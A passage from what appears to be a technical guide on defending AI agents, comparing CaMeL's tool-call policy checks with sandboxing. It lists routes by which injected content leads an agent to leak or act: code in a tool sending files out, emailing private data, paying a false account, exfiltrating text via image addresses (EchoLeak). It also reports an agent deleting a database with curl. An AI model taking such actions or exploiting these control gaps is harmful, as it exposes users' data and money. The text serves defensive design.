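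Misleading summaries are outside Agent-Sentry's scope because they don't involve an action that it could block.

### Using these checks with a sandbox

CaMeL's interpreter checks the tool calls in the program it runs, but not what happens inside a tool. If the program calls `run_python` or a shell, the code run by that call can open files and contact servers without another policy check. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with `curl`, so a policy on a separate database tool would not have stopped it.

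A sandbox can close this gap. If `run_python` receives only the three invoices and has no network, it can't read the tax return or send anything out. The interpreter can then give its result the combined label of the three invoices and check that label before `send_email` runs. This is where the two controls fit together best:

| Attempted action | Sandbox | Check on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Code in `run_python` sends a file to a server | Blocks it if the network is off | Can't detect it |
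| The agent emails the salary list to a stranger | Allows it, because email is permitted | Blocks it or asks the user |
| The agent pays a false account number from an invoice | Allows it if payments are permitted | Can only refuse or ask |
| The agent's answer contains an image address with private text | Can't stop it if the display program runs outside | Stops it only if displaying an answer also needs a policy |

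EchoLeak used the last of these routes. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL checks the inputs to tools but not the final answer it shows the user. A developer would therefore have to treat displaying an answer as another tool call, or stop the display program from loading external images.
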